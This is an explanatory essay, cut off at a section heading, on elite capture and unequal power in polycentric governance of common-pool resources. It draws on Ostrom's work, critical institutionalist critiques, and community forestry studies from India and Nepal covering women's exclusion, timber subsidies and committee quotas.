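# Elite Capture and Unequal Power in Polycentric Commons Governance

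## Shared resources, many centres of authority and the charge of elite capture

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, forest, groundwater basin or irrigation canal, is one where it is hard to exclude users and where each user's take leaves less for others. Polycentric governance is one way to manage such a resource. Several formally independent authorities adjust to each other without a single superior. For example, a village committee, a district forest office, a national court and a foreign donor may all have some say over the same forest.

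Supporters of this arrangement point to local knowledge, room for experiment and the safety of not depending on one ruler. Critics answer that taking part does not guarantee an equal say. Landowners, officials, dominant castes or powerful states may write the rules and take most of the benefits, an outcome researchers call elite capture. The dispute began with villages and small fisheries, but it applies to anything that no single authority controls, from the deep seabed to the joint restraint some people now propose for developers of artificial intelligence.

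### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's rules

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem of shared resources its best-known form in 1968, in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He imagined a pasture open to all, where a herder who adds an animal keeps everything it earns while all the herders share the damage to the grass. Suppose the extra animal earns its owner 1 and does damage worth c, spread evenly over n herders. The owner gains if c/n is below 1, but the group loses if c is above 1. With a hundred herders, an animal that does fifty times as much damage as it earns is still worth adding for its owner. Economists had described overuse before Hardin, but he stressed that the users themselves had no way out, as Elinor Ostrom observed in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*. Many readers concluded that a solution had to come from outside, usually from a government.

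Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career studying cases in which users of a shared resource managed to cooperate. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change*, Ostrom (2010) summarised case studies, field comparisons and laboratory experiments. She reported plenty of free riding but also a surprisingly large number of small and medium-sized groups that cooperate. She identified eight regularities in the arrangements that had lasted and called them design principles. The principles on rule-making, monitoring and sanctions bear directly on power.

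In lasting arrangements, most of the people affected by the rules take part in making and changing them. Ostrom (2005), in *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, supported this with the economist Pranab Bardhan's study of 48 irrigation systems in India. Where farmers believed that a local elite had made the rules, the canals were in significantly worse repair. Among the 480 farmers he interviewed, those who said that most farmers had made the rules had a higher opinion of the rules and of how well their neighbours followed them. Bardhan recorded what farmers perceived, and the causation could partly run the other way, since a farmer with a silted canal may be more inclined to blame the headman. Even so, Ostrom's own account includes elite rule-making among the things that go wrong in a commons.

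Monitors, too, are either users or people who answer to users. Ostrom cited a comparison of Ugandan forests in which over 70 percent of the sample plots in three government forests showed signs of illegal harvesting. The figure was only 20 percent in a private forest and in Echuya, a fourth government forest, where the government had asked members of the Abayanda community, who live in the forest, to keep watch.

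Sanctions start small and rise with repeated offences. The first penalty is often too light to deter anyone on its own, but the offender learns that others noticed, and everyone else learns that someone is checking. A persistent offender faces a heavier penalty each time and may finally have to leave. This system works only if the group can enforce the heavier penalties. A village can fine a poor household for cutting a tree, but it is much less certain that it can expel the man who owns the sawmill and lends his neighbours money.

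In Hardin's example the herders are all alike, so an even limit that saves the pasture helps each of them by the same amount. If one herder owns half the cattle, a limit of so many animals per household and a limit in proportion to existing herds may protect the grass equally well, but they divide the gains very differently. A group can therefore conserve its pasture and still leave most of its members with little.

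### Many centres of decision

Polycentric governance came into commons research from the study of American cities. Mid-twentieth-century reformers saw the metropolis's many overlapping governments as "organized chaos". They wanted one dominant centre, an ideal that Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) nicknamed "Gargantua". The three contrasted it with a polycentric system, which has "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other". Formal independence did not determine how the centres behaved in practice. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren considered them a system only to the extent that the centres took each other into account as competitors, made contracts and cooperated, or used central mechanisms to resolve conflicts.

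At first the idea applied only to governments. Vincent Ostrom explained a decade later, in *Polycentricity*, that the three had used "political" to mean governmental. By 2010 Elinor Ostrom, his wife and colleague, had extended the idea to units ranging from a family or a firm to an international regime, each with considerable independence to make rules within its own domain.

Early evidence on having many centres of authority was encouraging. In comparisons of police departments serving similar neighbourhoods, Ostrom and her colleagues never found a large department that outperformed smaller ones in the same metropolitan area at direct services to citizens. But the comparisons measured how well departments served the public, and a system can do well on that measure even if one resident has special influence over the police chief.

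Ostrom also made a more abstract argument about error in an earlier essay, *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*. She imagined a coast where one policy change in ten fails. Under a single agency, each failure affects the whole coast. If three independent authorities each make their own rules, the chance that all three fail at once is one in a thousand (the essay gives one in a hundred, which is the figure for two authorities). This calculation assumes that the authorities' failures are unrelated, which holds for honest mistakes about fish but not if the same few families own the boats in every harbour. The failures then have a common cause, and adding more harbours does little to reduce the risk.

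Under this definition, units can be formally independent and still differ enormously in wealth, information and force. The political scientist Michael McGinnis, summarising the Ostroms' many descriptions, also places the units within "an overarching system of law" or, more loosely, a shared stock of rules, norms and understandings. A city that cheats its neighbour can expect to face it in court, but a sovereign state that does the same may not.

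### Local tyranny and Ostrom's reply

Ostrom listed "local tyrannies" among the limits of highly decentralized systems. She wrote that some self-organized systems are controlled by a local leader or a power elite who change the rules only when they expect to gain further advantage. The problem is worse where leaving is difficult and milder where users can choose whether to submit to the local regime.

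Her answer, a page later, was to add layers of governance. Larger, general-purpose governments are responsible for protecting all citizens' rights and overseeing how smaller units use their authority, so they can deal with local tyranny and unfair exclusion. Elsewhere in the chapter she wrote that a forum for resolving conflicts above the level of the local resource reduces elite capture, presumably because the losers can take complaints to a body that the local elite does not run. In 2010 she applied the same answer to climate policy, again listing "local tyrants" among the problems that larger units can address.

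Later defenders of polycentric governance use this to distinguish it from plain decentralization. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Self-Governance, Polycentricity, and Environmental Policy* argues that pushing every decision down to the lowest level could turn each jurisdiction into its own small tyranny, whereas nested and overlapping units check one another. Competition adds a second check because citizens who dislike their rulers can move, though the text concedes that moving is expensive for many people.

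The cases therefore test the claim that when the strong dominate a small unit, overlapping larger units can correct the domination. Ostrom chose the word "can" deliberately. She promised no optimal combination of rules, and in 2010 she wrote that no institutional arrangement can totally eliminate opportunism. But a claim that correction is merely possible is almost impossible to refute, and it is little help to people who are dominated, such as tenant farmers. A useful version of the claim would specify how often larger units correct domination, and under what conditions.

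One of Ostrom's own examples supports her reply to the charge of elite capture. In the mid-1970s a court upheld the right of Indian tribes in Washington State, under treaties more than a century old, to half the salmon passing through their normal fishing grounds. The state then had to manage the fishery jointly with 21 tribes, and Ostrom judged the new system much better than the old one. But state and federal agencies had dominated the old system, so the size of the governing bodies had been part of the problem. The tribes benefited from having treaties and a court that could enforce them against a government.

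Ostrom's 2005 chapter also suggests an objection. Annual World Bank spending on "community driven" projects rose from $325 million in 1996 to over $2 billion in 2003, and Ostrom saw major risks of elite capture and fraud in such programmes. She described large infrastructure schemes that bring substantial profits to big landholders and political support to the government that builds them. In such a scheme, the larger unit has no incentive to correct the local elite because both benefit from the arrangement. The reply therefore works only if the larger unit learns of the abuse, has authority over the abuser and has some reason to side with the weak, which is the easiest of the three conditions to take for granted.

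Exit can also help both the weak and the powerful. It protects a poor fisher who can move to another harbour, but it strengthens anyone who would lose little by leaving. Ostrom herself said that one advantage of larger units is that they restrain wealthy people from escaping into tax havens. Bargaining theorists would say that the rich have a better outside option, which is what an actor would get if it refused to cooperate.

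### Elite capture, elite control and elite leadership

"Elite capture" covers several distinct things. It generally means that the more privileged members of a collective body dominate its decisions or take an outsized share of its benefits. Andersson, Smith and colleagues use the term the same way in *Wealth and the distribution of benefits from tropical forests*, where elites may control decision-making forums, monopolize what the group shares, or do both.

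Control of decisions and capture of benefits often go together, for reasons that Andersson and colleagues explain. The village head may be the only link between the village and an outside programme. Wealthier households have more influence over collective decisions, and they can use it to steer a programme's benefits towards themselves or to gain access to the best stands of forest. But a rich household can also earn more from a forest that is open to everyone on the same terms, because it owns a chainsaw and a truck and can hire labour. A survey may show the same income gap in both cases, but the first calls for changing who decides, while the second may call for credit or shared equipment for the poor. An unequal share is therefore a reason to investigate who controls the rules, but it is not enough to show that elites do.

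Elites can also control a project without capturing it. In their 2007 work on Indonesia, Aniruddha Dasgupta and Victoria Beard used "elite control" for cases in which elites run a project's decisions but people outside the elite still benefit, and "elite capture" for cases in which elites dominate and corrupt local planning. Fritzen, who studied community projects in Indonesia in the same period, found that elite control of project decisions was pervasive, but that its effects can depend on how leaders answer to others, for instance on whether villagers elect them. Critics therefore need more than evidence of elite control to show capture. Somebody has to keep the accounts and argue with the district office, and the person with the schooling and free time to do it is rarely the poorest in the village. Such leadership serves the group when the benefits reach the other members and those members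 can replace the leader.

### What the critics dispute

The critics come from several disciplines. The anthropologist David Mosse studied village irrigation reservoirs in south India. *The Critical Institutional Analysis and Development (CIAD) Framework* (Whaley, 2018) cites him for the view that institutions tend to reflect, and often entrench, historically specific relations of power. Michael Goldman argued that commons scholars' expertise served the large development agencies. Arun Agrawal, himself a leading commons researcher, objected in *Sustainable Governance of Common-Pool Resources* (2003) that the field had identified far more causal variables than anyone could analyse carefully. He also objected that it treated property institutions as apolitical and assumed that users' interests exist before politics begins. Jesse Ribot has argued that governments often decentralize by handing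 powers to local bodies that do not answer to local people. With Nancy Peluso, he has also argued that the ability to benefit from a resource differs from the right to do so. Frances Cleaver named much of this work critical institutionalism, a school that explains resource institutions by history, social identity and unequal power as well as by deliberate design. It overlaps with political ecology, the study of how political and economic power shapes access to, and control of, the environment.

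Critical institutionalists disagree with Ostrom partly about where rules come from. She described users crafting rules to solve a problem. Cleaver and de Koning (2015), in *Furthering critical institutionalism*, doubt that people design institutions so cleanly. They describe bricolage, in which people piece together working arrangements from whatever rules, customs and relationships are at hand. These materials bring existing differences in rank into the new arrangement. A new water committee that draws its authority from the chief's court, for example, also takes on the chief's standing over women and newcomers. Even a rule that most users formally approved may therefore reflect the power of a few.

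The more damaging point is that the larger units may not be neutral. Cleaver and de Koning want local arrangements to be understood within the wider political economy, which shapes who can gain a resource or negotiate for one. On that view, the state's land laws and alliances helped decide who was powerful in the village, and an appeal to higher authorities may reach people who profit from the local order.

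Ostrom addressed power in her writing on local tyrannies, corruption and donor money, and Cleaver and de Koning acknowledge a debt to her work. The disagreement is over how far added layers of authority can be relied on to help the weak. Whaley notes that critical institutionalists look for hidden and even seemingly invisible forms of power, and that their variety of theories threatens a "methodological quagmire". If power explains every outcome, including the fair ones, no case could count as evidence against the theory.

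### Three questions for every case

Some plainer tests help to keep both sides honest. Who sets the rules? Who gains and who pays? Can anyone sanction the strongest member?

A user group's constitution is seldom enough to establish who controls its rules. Drafting the text, applying it from day to day and persuading others to see the problem in a particular way are all forms of power, and so is the ability to block a change. For example, a committee on which poor households hold half the seats may have little freedom if a forest officer has to approve its plan.

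Gains and losses must be measured against a baseline, which could be equal shares, each member's contribution, or what each member had before the arrangement began. Contribution is closer to Ostrom's own standard than equal shares. She held that lasting systems allocate benefits in proportion to inputs, and warned that people stop following the rules when others take the benefits and contribute little. Averages for a whole village are not enough, because a grazing ban can leave a forest healthier and the average household better off while ruining the one family that lived by its goats.

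The question about sanctions is the hardest to answer from documents, since almost every set of rules provides for penalties on paper. The evidence that matters is a record of somebody powerful being penalised for breaking a rule, or of weaker members getting an outside body to act. Such a record shows what researchers call countervailing power, the capacity of weaker members or outside bodies to check a dominant actor. An absence of penalties is ambiguous, because the strongest member may have obeyed the rules, or may have written them so that obeying meant giving up nothing.

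A commons is ruled by the strongest, in the sense used here, only when all three questions have bad answers: the strongest actor sets the rules, takes a share that reflects its strength, and faces no one able to sanction it for breaking them. Many unequal commons do not meet all three conditions. For example, a headman may draft the rules but still be bound by them, paying his fines like everyone else.

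## Community forests in India and Nepal

In 1998 and 1999 the economist Bina Agarwal visited 87 village groups that protect forests in five Indian states and two districts of Nepal. Many were doing well by the usual standard. Within five to seven years of keeping people and cattle out, young trees covered many badly degraded tracts of semi-arid India, and some villages had won conservation awards. In Pingot, a village in Gujarat that had won one, women spoke of the award with resentment because the men who now protected the forest kept them out of it, though they used to gather firewood there.

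Agarwal (2001), in *The Hidden Side Of Group Behaviour*, drew on these visits and on other people's case studies to ask who had borne the burden of the regrowth. She called the visits exploratory and relied mostly on unstructured interviews, so her counts describe only the groups she visited, not South Asia as a whole.

Most of the groups belonged to government programmes. Under India's Joint Forest Management, launched in 1990, villagers and the forest department share the work of restoring degraded forest. The villagers may take most products other than timber, plus 25 to 50 percent of the mature timber, depending on the state. Nepal's programme, launched in 1993, entitles a forest user group to all the benefits, although the government can take back a forest it considers mismanaged. Some Indian groups began on their own. The forest councils in the hills of Uttar Pradesh, known as van panchayats,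 date from the 1930s, under British rule. A typical group therefore answers to some degree to its own members, to a forest office and often to a non-governmental organisation (NGO) or a foreign donor.

### Who counted as a member

Older village commons typically let every resident use the forest. The new groups tied that right to membership, or to rules drawn up by a few villagers, who were often self-appointed. A woman who had always gathered wood as a resident could lose that right without anyone deciding to expel her.

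Agarwal had information on the membership rules of 22 Indian states. Eight allowed one member per household, always the male head. Another eight had amended their rules to admit both spouses, or one man and one woman, and only three admitted every adult. In Nepal the household was the unit of membership, and households headed by a man were listed under his name. Women usually made up less than 10 percent of the general body, the assembly of all members, in India's joint management groups. In seven user groups in eastern Nepal they were 3.5 percent of the recorded users. In another study, only nine of 50 van panchayats had any women members.

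A rule of one member per household treats all households alike and does not mention women, but it excludes them because villagers and officials already saw the man as speaking for the household. Critical institutionalists would recognise this as bricolage, since the new group adopted the existing idea of a household head and, with it, the ranking of men above women.

State governments, not village elites, had written these membership rules. Ostrom expected larger units to be able to correct local tyranny, but here the larger unit had helped create the exclusion. Several states later corrected it after pressure from NGOs and sympathetic officials. Agarwal considered this the easy part of the bargaining because village women did not have to fight for it themselves. But news of the change spread slowly. In West Bengal, four years after the state had opened membership to women, barely two fifths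 of the members of 19 groups knew about it.

Women who joined faced a second barrier at the meetings. Villagers expected women of good character to stay away from places where men gathered, and a woman who came anyway might have to sit on the floor or at the back while the men sat on cots. Women were not supposed to contradict senior male relatives in public. Meetings also clashed with cooking and feeding the cattle, and in some van panchayats they took four hours in the middle of the day. In Nepal's Dang district, the chairman of one group told Agarwal that women were illiterate and that if they came the men might as well stay at home. Agarwal asked men who made this kind of complaint whether they could read, and several could not.

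An executive committee of about 9 to 15 people held day-to-day power and usually met about once a month. Many Indian states had begun to require women on the committee, with minimums ranging from two or three members to a third of the seats. Other women rarely chose these members. Male committee members sometimes picked them in their absence and without asking them, and in Nepal some women did not know they sat on a committee. Of 20 groups studied in West Bengal, 12 had no woman on the committee. Poverty also kept people out, and landless families in these groups had hardly any committee seats, though they were present in most of the general bodies.

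### Closed forests and longer walks

Men mostly paid the membership fees and the guard's wages, and spent time patrolling. Women bore most of the burden of closing the forest because they had to find firewood and fodder elsewhere.

Firewood was available in the forests of 80 of the 87 groups. Forty-five of these groups had banned its collection: 21 never opened the forest at all, and 24 opened it for a few days a year. The other 35 allowed some gathering, usually of fallen twigs and branches. (Agarwal puts the groups with bans at 60 percent, but 45 out of 80 is 56 percent.)

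Early in the Indian programme, the researcher Madhu Sarin found that collecting a headload of firewood at some protected sites in Gujarat and West Bengal took four to five hours, up from one to two. The distance walked had increased from half a kilometre to eight or nine kilometres. These figures are not averages, but Agarwal found that shortages persisted in many regions even after eight to ten years of protection. The exceptions were places with thicker forest in Orissa, Karnataka and Madhya Pradesh, where protection had increased the supply.

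Women coped by burning dung, crop waste or dry leaves, which need constant tending, or by going without a fire for warmth in the Nepali winter. Landless women had fewer of these fuels because they had no crop waste and few cattle. Some in Nepal's Kaski district told Agarwal that they went out at night to steal wood, feeling their way with a stick.

A ban on cutting is plausibly justified for the first few years, since a degraded forest needs rest and everyone gains once it recovers. Agarwal thought the groups could probably have allowed more cutting in later years without harm, because their forests were large. Nine of the 19 groups she visited in Gujarat protected more than 100 hectares, and by one estimate some Gujarat villages had many times the forest they needed to be self-sufficient in fuel. She thought more cutting would probably have been harmless even if that estimate was too high.

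The way bans ended also suggests that ecology was not the only consideration. In two cases in Gujarat, the rule changed when someone with more leverage than the women who opposed it wanted it changed. In one village, the committee agreed to open the forest for a few days each year only after women quarrelled with the guard so persistently that he threatened to resign. Elsewhere, an NGO's staff raised the women's complaints at a meeting and obtained a similar concession.

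The benefits were also unequal. In Orissa, all-male youth clubs had closed some forests, sold the wood and spent much of the money on a religious festival or a clubhouse. Most groups that shared out wood or grass gave equal amounts to every household that had helped protect the forest, which is close to Ostrom's standard. But labourers who were away all day could not easily join a patrol, and norms of seclusion kept some women from joining. The hours that women spent walking to other forests did not count as a contribution, although the regrowth depended on those trips.

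Excluding women also weakened forest protection. Women knew the forest better than the men, and in one Gujarat village they showed Agarwal illegal cuttings that the male patrol had missed. Many women patrolled informally but had to report offenders to the men's committee, and some gave up when the committee failed to punish the people they had caught. Women were often the offenders too. In a van panchayat village that Arun Agrawal studied, they made up 70 to 80 percent of reported offenders between 1951 and 1991, and many came from poor and low-caste households. The penalties imposed there over those four decades are therefore not evidence that anyone checked the village's powerful members.

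Wealth alone does not explain this pattern. Women in middling peasant households also ran short of fuel, and a man in a poor household could have a vote that his wife lacked. A survey that only compares rich households with poor ones would miss this difference within households. When groups paid out cash, it usually went to men, who often spent it on gambling, drink or other things for themselves.

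### From a name on the list to a say in decisions

Participation can mean anything from appearing on a list to changing a decision. In *Participatory exclusions, community forestry, and gender* (2001), Agarwal divided it into six levels. The descriptions below follow her slightly revised 2010 version, reworded to describe a village woman.

| Level | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Nominal | She is a member of the group |
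| Passive | She hears about decisions afterwards, or attends meetings and listens without speaking |
| Consultative | The group asks her opinion on particular matters, with no guarantee that it will count |
| Activity-specific | She takes on particular tasks, as a volunteer or because the group asks her to |
| Active | She gives her opinion whether or not anyone asks for it, or takes other initiatives |
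| Interactive, or empowering | She has a voice and influence in the group's decisions, and may hold office |

On this scale, most of the women in Agarwal's 87 villages had not reached even the lowest level, nominal participation. Some women who were not members still patrolled and fought fires, which counts as fourth-level participation. A van panchayat member in the Uttar Pradesh hills told Agarwal that she only signed, or said that she agreed, so she was a passive participant even though she held a seat. People therefore do not always move through the levels in order. The levels are still useful for checking official claims, because a government that counts women on committees is measuring only nominal participation.

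### How many seats make a difference

Campaigners around the world had settled on a third of the seats as the share that gives women a real voice, mostly without testing it. Agarwal (2010), in *Does Women's Proportional Strength Affect their Participation?*, tested it with data she collected in 2000 and 2001 from 135 forest groups, 65 in Gujarat and 70 in Nepal. She excluded all-male and all-female committees, leaving 57 mixed committees in Gujarat and 38 in Nepal.

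A committee with more women is more likely to have at least one woman at a meeting, even if each woman is no more likely to attend. If each woman comes to half the meetings, and each decides independently, a committee with two women will have no woman present at a quarter of its meetings, and a committee with four will have none present at about 6 percent. Agarwal therefore also calculated an attendance rate. For each meeting, she divided the number of committee women present by the total number of women on the committee, and then she averaged the results. If a committee has three women, and two, three, one and none of them come to its four meetings, the rate is (2/3 + 3/3 + 1/3 + 0)/4, or 0.5. A higher rate on committees with more women would mean that each woman was more likely to come.

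She then compared committees with different shares of women, allowing for factors such as who had started the group or made its rules, how much land committee members owned and whether firewood was scarce. The table shows the estimated differences from committees where women held less than a quarter of the seats. Figures in italics are not statistically significant at the 10 percent level.

| Difference from committees under 25% women | Gujarat, 25% to under 33% | Gujarat, 33% or more | Nepal, 25% to under 33% | Nepal, 33% or more |
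|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings with no woman present (percentage points) | −36 | *−20* | −37 | −37 |
| Attendance rate of committee women | +0.35 | *+0.07* | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| Chance that at least some women speak (percentage points) | *−21* | +48 | *+14* | +27 |

Women's attendance improved once they held about a quarter of the committee seats. It did not improve further when their share rose above a third, and in Gujarat it fell back, perhaps because few committees there had so many women. Women spoke up more only when they held at least a third of the seats. Gujarat's legal minimum of two women made up 18 percent of a typical 11-member committee, which was below the level at which either attendance or speaking up improved. Three women would make up 27 percent of such a committee, and four would make up 36 percent.

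Women spoke at meetings more often than they influenced decisions. Agarwal asked women in Gujarat whether speaking up had changed any committee decision, and 17 percent said it had. In Nepal, women in about a third of the groups reported the same. Women's influence could depend heavily on the man chairing the meeting. At one Gujarat meeting, a woman suggested placing a cattle trough near a well between two hamlets. Some men said they would not accept the idea just because she had proposed it, and it prevailed only after the president called it the most reasonable solution. In another village, the president silenced both women and men.

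In Gujarat, women attended and spoke more when their committee had more landless women, who had the most to lose from a closed forest. Attendance was lower in villages where land ownership was more unequal, but including landless women on the committee could partly offset this. Agarwal concluded that women do not need to be equal in wealth and status before they can assert themselves. Illiteracy made almost no difference to whether women spoke.

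The samples are small, with 32 to 38 committees per estimate, and nobody assigned the women's seats at random. Some committees had more women because the village had a history of women's groups or because a local NGO worker had encouraged it, and either could have made women more outspoken whatever their numbers. Still, on 78 percent of the Gujarat committees and 85 percent of the Nepali ones, women told Agarwal that having other women present helped them greatly to speak.

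### Cheap timber in Nepal's lowlands

Families need firewood daily, but few sell enough of it to become rich. More money is at stake in the Terai, the lowland strip along Nepal's border with India, where forests hold valuable hardwoods such as sal. *Can Timber Rents Better Contribute to Poverty Alleviation Through Community Forestry* notes that trees there grow relatively fast and are easier to sell because markets are easy to reach.

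Vegard Iversen and colleagues (2006), in *High Value Forests, Hidden Economies and Elite Capture*, traced where the money went in one timber-rich user group. The group sold timber to its members for Rs 300 per cubic foot, when the wood was worth up to Rs 600. A member who bought the full quota of 50 cubic feet therefore gained up to Rs 15,000, but had to pay Rs 15,000 in advance.

Two neighbours, a shopkeeper and a farm labourer, may have the same right to buy timber worth Rs 30,000 for Rs 15,000. If the labourer cannot raise the money, only the shopkeeper benefits. Both have still been treated equally under the rules, and the group's accounts show an ordinary sale at the approved price.

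Few people who lived on daily wages could have saved enough to pay the advance. Chakraborty (2001), in *Stability and outcomes of common property institutions in forestry*, found that the lowest daily wages in the Terai district of Banke in 1997 were Rs 50 to 60 for men and Rs 20 to 30 for women. At those rates, the advance equalled at least 250 days' pay for a man and at least 500 for a woman, though wages in the timber-rich group may have been higher a few years later.

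Iversen and colleagues called the discount a hidden subsidy and estimated it at Rs 1.5 million. The harvest's net benefit was Rs 2.325 million, so nearly two thirds of the gain went to those who could afford to buy the timber. At a discount of Rs 300 per cubic foot, the subsidy corresponds to 5,000 cubic feet, or 100 full quotas. The estimate is sensitive to the market price, and it would fall to Rs 1 million if the wood were worth Rs 500 per cubic foot instead of Rs 600.

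People who protect a forest may reasonably expect cheap wood for their houses, and a poor family that needs a roof beam would suffer if the group charged the full market price. A low price for members is therefore not corrupt in itself, but this discount benefited people according to how much cash they had. If the group had charged more and divided the extra money equally, the labourer would have gained as much as the shopkeeper. Letting members pay in instalments or sell their quotas to neighbours would also have helped. The most influential members had little reason to propose these changes, because they were likely to be the ones who could pay in advance.

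Some of the timber never came before the members' assembly. Iversen and colleagues found an illicit harvest alongside the approved one and estimated the hidden transactions at Rs 436,000. This is 14 percent of the total value of the harvest, which was therefore about Rs 3.1 million, and about 19 percent of the net benefit. Their text mistakenly gives the 14 percent as a share of the net benefit.

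The subsidy was more than three times as large as the hidden transactions, but it broke no rule, so an auditor looking only for theft would have missed it and found only the hidden transactions. The assembly could in principle have voted to raise the price, since everyone knew what it was, but it could not vote on a harvest its members had never heard about.

The group went through nine chairmanship terms in less than ten years. Members may have been holding chairmen accountable by removing those who abused their position, or rival factions may equally have been taking turns at a profitable post. Either way, replacing the chairman was not enough to make the arrangement fair, because the discount favoured people with cash whoever was in charge.

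The researchers deliberately chose a small number of groups, so their evidence cannot show how common such losses are across the Terai. Answering that question requires a wider sample, such as a comparison of 56 forests. Seeley, Francis and colleagues (2003), in *Social Structure, Livelihoods and the Management of Common Pool Resources in Nepal*, describe the paper's research project, which covered five locations in two districts over 18 months. Political instability strongly affected the fieldwork, and the researchers had to check sensitive information repeatedly against different sources. A larger survey would have given better averages but would probably have missed the illicit timber, which villagers have reason to hide from survey researchers.

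Seeley and colleagues found that the forest department was trying to tighten its control over the more valuable Terai forests instead of handing them over. They also concluded that changing a group's membership rules would not by itself give poor women and men the access they needed. The labourer in the example above lacked access despite already being a member.

### More favourable findings in the Terai

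Chakraborty had reached a more favourable view of the Terai a few years earlier. In March and April 1997 he and his colleagues visited eight user groups in Banke and Dhanusha districts. Chakraborty judged seven of the eight stable, meaning that their members complied with the rules and seldom changed them. The groups had also protected their forests well. One village had guarded its forest for 17 years, and the forest had dense sal trees three to eight metres high. Many observers doubted that community forestry could work in the Terai because landholdings were so unequal and there were so many recent migrants.

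Chakraborty found that the groups were unequal. Large farmers generally sat on the committees, and they seemed to have put themselves forward for approval at a general meeting instead of winning a real election. Some committees included women and landless members because donors or forest officials insisted on it, but these members did not appear to be very active. Chakraborty saw this hierarchy as one reason the groups were stable, since village leaders could get agreement to the rules and enforce them. Dasgupta and Beard would call that elite control, and whether it was also capture depends on how the gains were shared.

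Chakraborty argued that every member would benefit in the long run, because without protection the forest would continue to shrink. In the short run, the poor suffered most from the closures, while landowners had their own trees and could wait. Several landless villagers, including a basket weaver, told the team that they opposed community forestry. Most groups gave all members equal rights to forest products. Chakraborty thought this could count as fair in itself, although it also perpetuated existing inequalities.

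He concluded that the poor would be worse off under state or private ownership. Private tree-growing did little for people with no land and no money for wood. State forests were deteriorating, and officials took bribes from people who used the forests to meet basic needs. This is a serious argument, because an unequal commons may still be the best arrangement available to its weakest members. But the long-run gain was a forecast, and closure was already causing hardship.

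The poor could bear those costs partly because they could get fuelwood elsewhere. In the communities Chakraborty visited, most of the fuelwood came illegally from nearby government forests, and only one group met all its needs from its own forest. This also reduced the pressure on committees to share, since the people with the greatest need had another source of wood. Chakraborty doubted that the poor would continue to obey the rules if they lost that source and had no substitute fuel.

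The value of the forests best explains why these findings differ from those of Iversen and colleagues. Forest officials had an informal rule against handing over well-stocked forests, so most of the groups Chakraborty visited had received degraded land. A committee in charge of young trees has little to steal and little cheap timber to distribute. Seeley and colleagues associate unstable leadership particularly with groups that manage high-value forests. If so, successful protection could eventually lead to these problems as young trees grow into valuable timber.

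Chakraborty measured compliance and regrowth during short visits, whereas Iversen and colleagues tracked where the money went during a harvest, so a group could do well on his measures and badly on theirs. In most of the villages Chakraborty studied, the less powerful users did not object to the rules when he interviewed them, but he noted that they depended on richer neighbours for work at harvest time and could not risk complaining too strongly.

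Higher authorities supported the groups in Chakraborty's study. If an offender refused to pay a fine, forest staff collected it, and if the district forest office tried to take a forest back, the group could appeal to the regional director. This appeal protected the group from the department but did not help a landless member who objected to the group's own committee. Lower-level forest officials stood to lose their income from bribes when a forest passed to a village, and Chakraborty reported that they delayed the transfers as long as they could.

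### Nepal's groups today

Nepal had about 9,100 user groups in 2000, covering 11.4 percent of its forest land. It now has more than 23,000, and according to *Justice and Equity in Community Forestry* they manage about 2.58 million hectares, over 36 percent of the country's forest. The article credits them with restoring forest cover lost in the 1970s and 1980s and supporting livelihoods, but it cautions against calling them simply a success.

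After Agarwal's survey, Nepal issued national guidelines in 2009 that called for women to hold half the seats on each committee, well above the quarter to a third at which she had found a difference. *Affirmative Policy in Nepal’s Community Forestry* draws on 80 interviews, mainly with the men and women on the executive committees of a few user groups, and on separate group interviews with poorer and wealthier women who had no seat. The researchers found that the quota had so far done little for substantive participation. Election procedures, local authorities and families affected whether a woman who held a seat could use it. A few of the women had become more aware of male domination because they could compare the official talk of equality with what happened at their own meetings. The researchers saw that awareness as a precondition for challenging male domination.

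This does not refute Agarwal's result, but her figures may overstate what adding women to committees achieves when the national government requires it. Most of the committees she studied in Nepal included women although no law required it, so someone in the village had wanted them there. Under a quota, the men who run a committee can fill half the seats with women they expect to stay quiet. She also measured attendance and speech, which can improve without any change in who controls the plan or the money.

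Recent evidence from Nepal fits that reading. Women do much of the planting and collecting in community forests but still have little part in preparing management plans, raising funds or monitoring. But committee seats can affect who benefits. In Baglung, one of the hill districts in Agarwal's survey, poor and disadvantaged households have received more forest products from groups where they held more committee seats.

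Mazumder, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing identity politics in forest governance through women-led conservation movements*, contrast token seats on official forest bodies with what women have won through their own forest rights movements. Their review covers Nepal's user groups and cases from India, Bangladesh, Bhutan and Sri Lanka. Some of the studies they reviewed found that forests and communities did significantly better where women gained leadership, though villages that accept women as leaders may differ in other ways that explain part of the improvement. Mazumder and colleagues also describe these gains as fragile because elite capture, inefficient officials and market pressure often undermine them. They urge governments to go beyond quotas and redistribute power and resources.

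Barshani Joshi of RECOFTC, a regional organisation that promotes community forestry, describes workshops at which members of Nepali user groups looked for gaps in how their groups shared benefits and handled grievances. They also identified steps they would take to make both fairer. A grievance procedure could let the labourer without Rs 15,000 challenge the timber price, provided that the people who hear the complaint did not buy the timber themselves.

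## A village in Andhra Pradesh and a comparison of 56 forests

Mohammed Nagar, a village in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, took part in Joint Forest Management for ten years. In that time local elites captured the programme and then lost much of their control over it. Saito-Jensen, Nathan and Treue (2010) studied the village in *Beyond elite capture?* to understand why capture happens under rules meant to prevent it, and whether it lasts.

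The official rules included safeguards against elite capture. They called for different social groups to be represented in the decision-making bodies, for regular elections, for members to make and carry out rules together, and for open records. Elites captured the programme anyway. Saito-Jensen and colleagues mainly blamed the pre-existing social structure and weaknesses in the rules meant to protect marginalised groups. Each cause makes the other worse. For example, a reserved seat does little for a labourer who would have to contradict his employer to use it.

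Capture declined over time, and Saito-Jensen and colleagues concluded that it is a possible but not necessarily permanent result of community management. They also concluded that such programmes may make forest management fairer and more democratic in the long term. A researcher who visited only during the years of capture would have recorded a failure, though a later visit might have shown a success. Much of the evidence from South Asian forests comes from short visits, like those Chakraborty made to eight groups in the Terai, so it may describe an early stage rather than the outcome. Andersson and colleagues follow Jens Friis Lund and Moeko Saito-Jensen in asking researchers to describe carefully what form capture takes and what results from it, which is hard to do without returning to the same village.

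A decline can also be misleading. Elites who lose a committee election may still influence the winner, and those who used to work through a proxy may run themselves. A new chairman may not change who benefits, as happened in the timber-rich group in the Terai. One village is enough to show that capture can end, but we would need many more cases to estimate how often it does.

### 174 groups before and after decentralization

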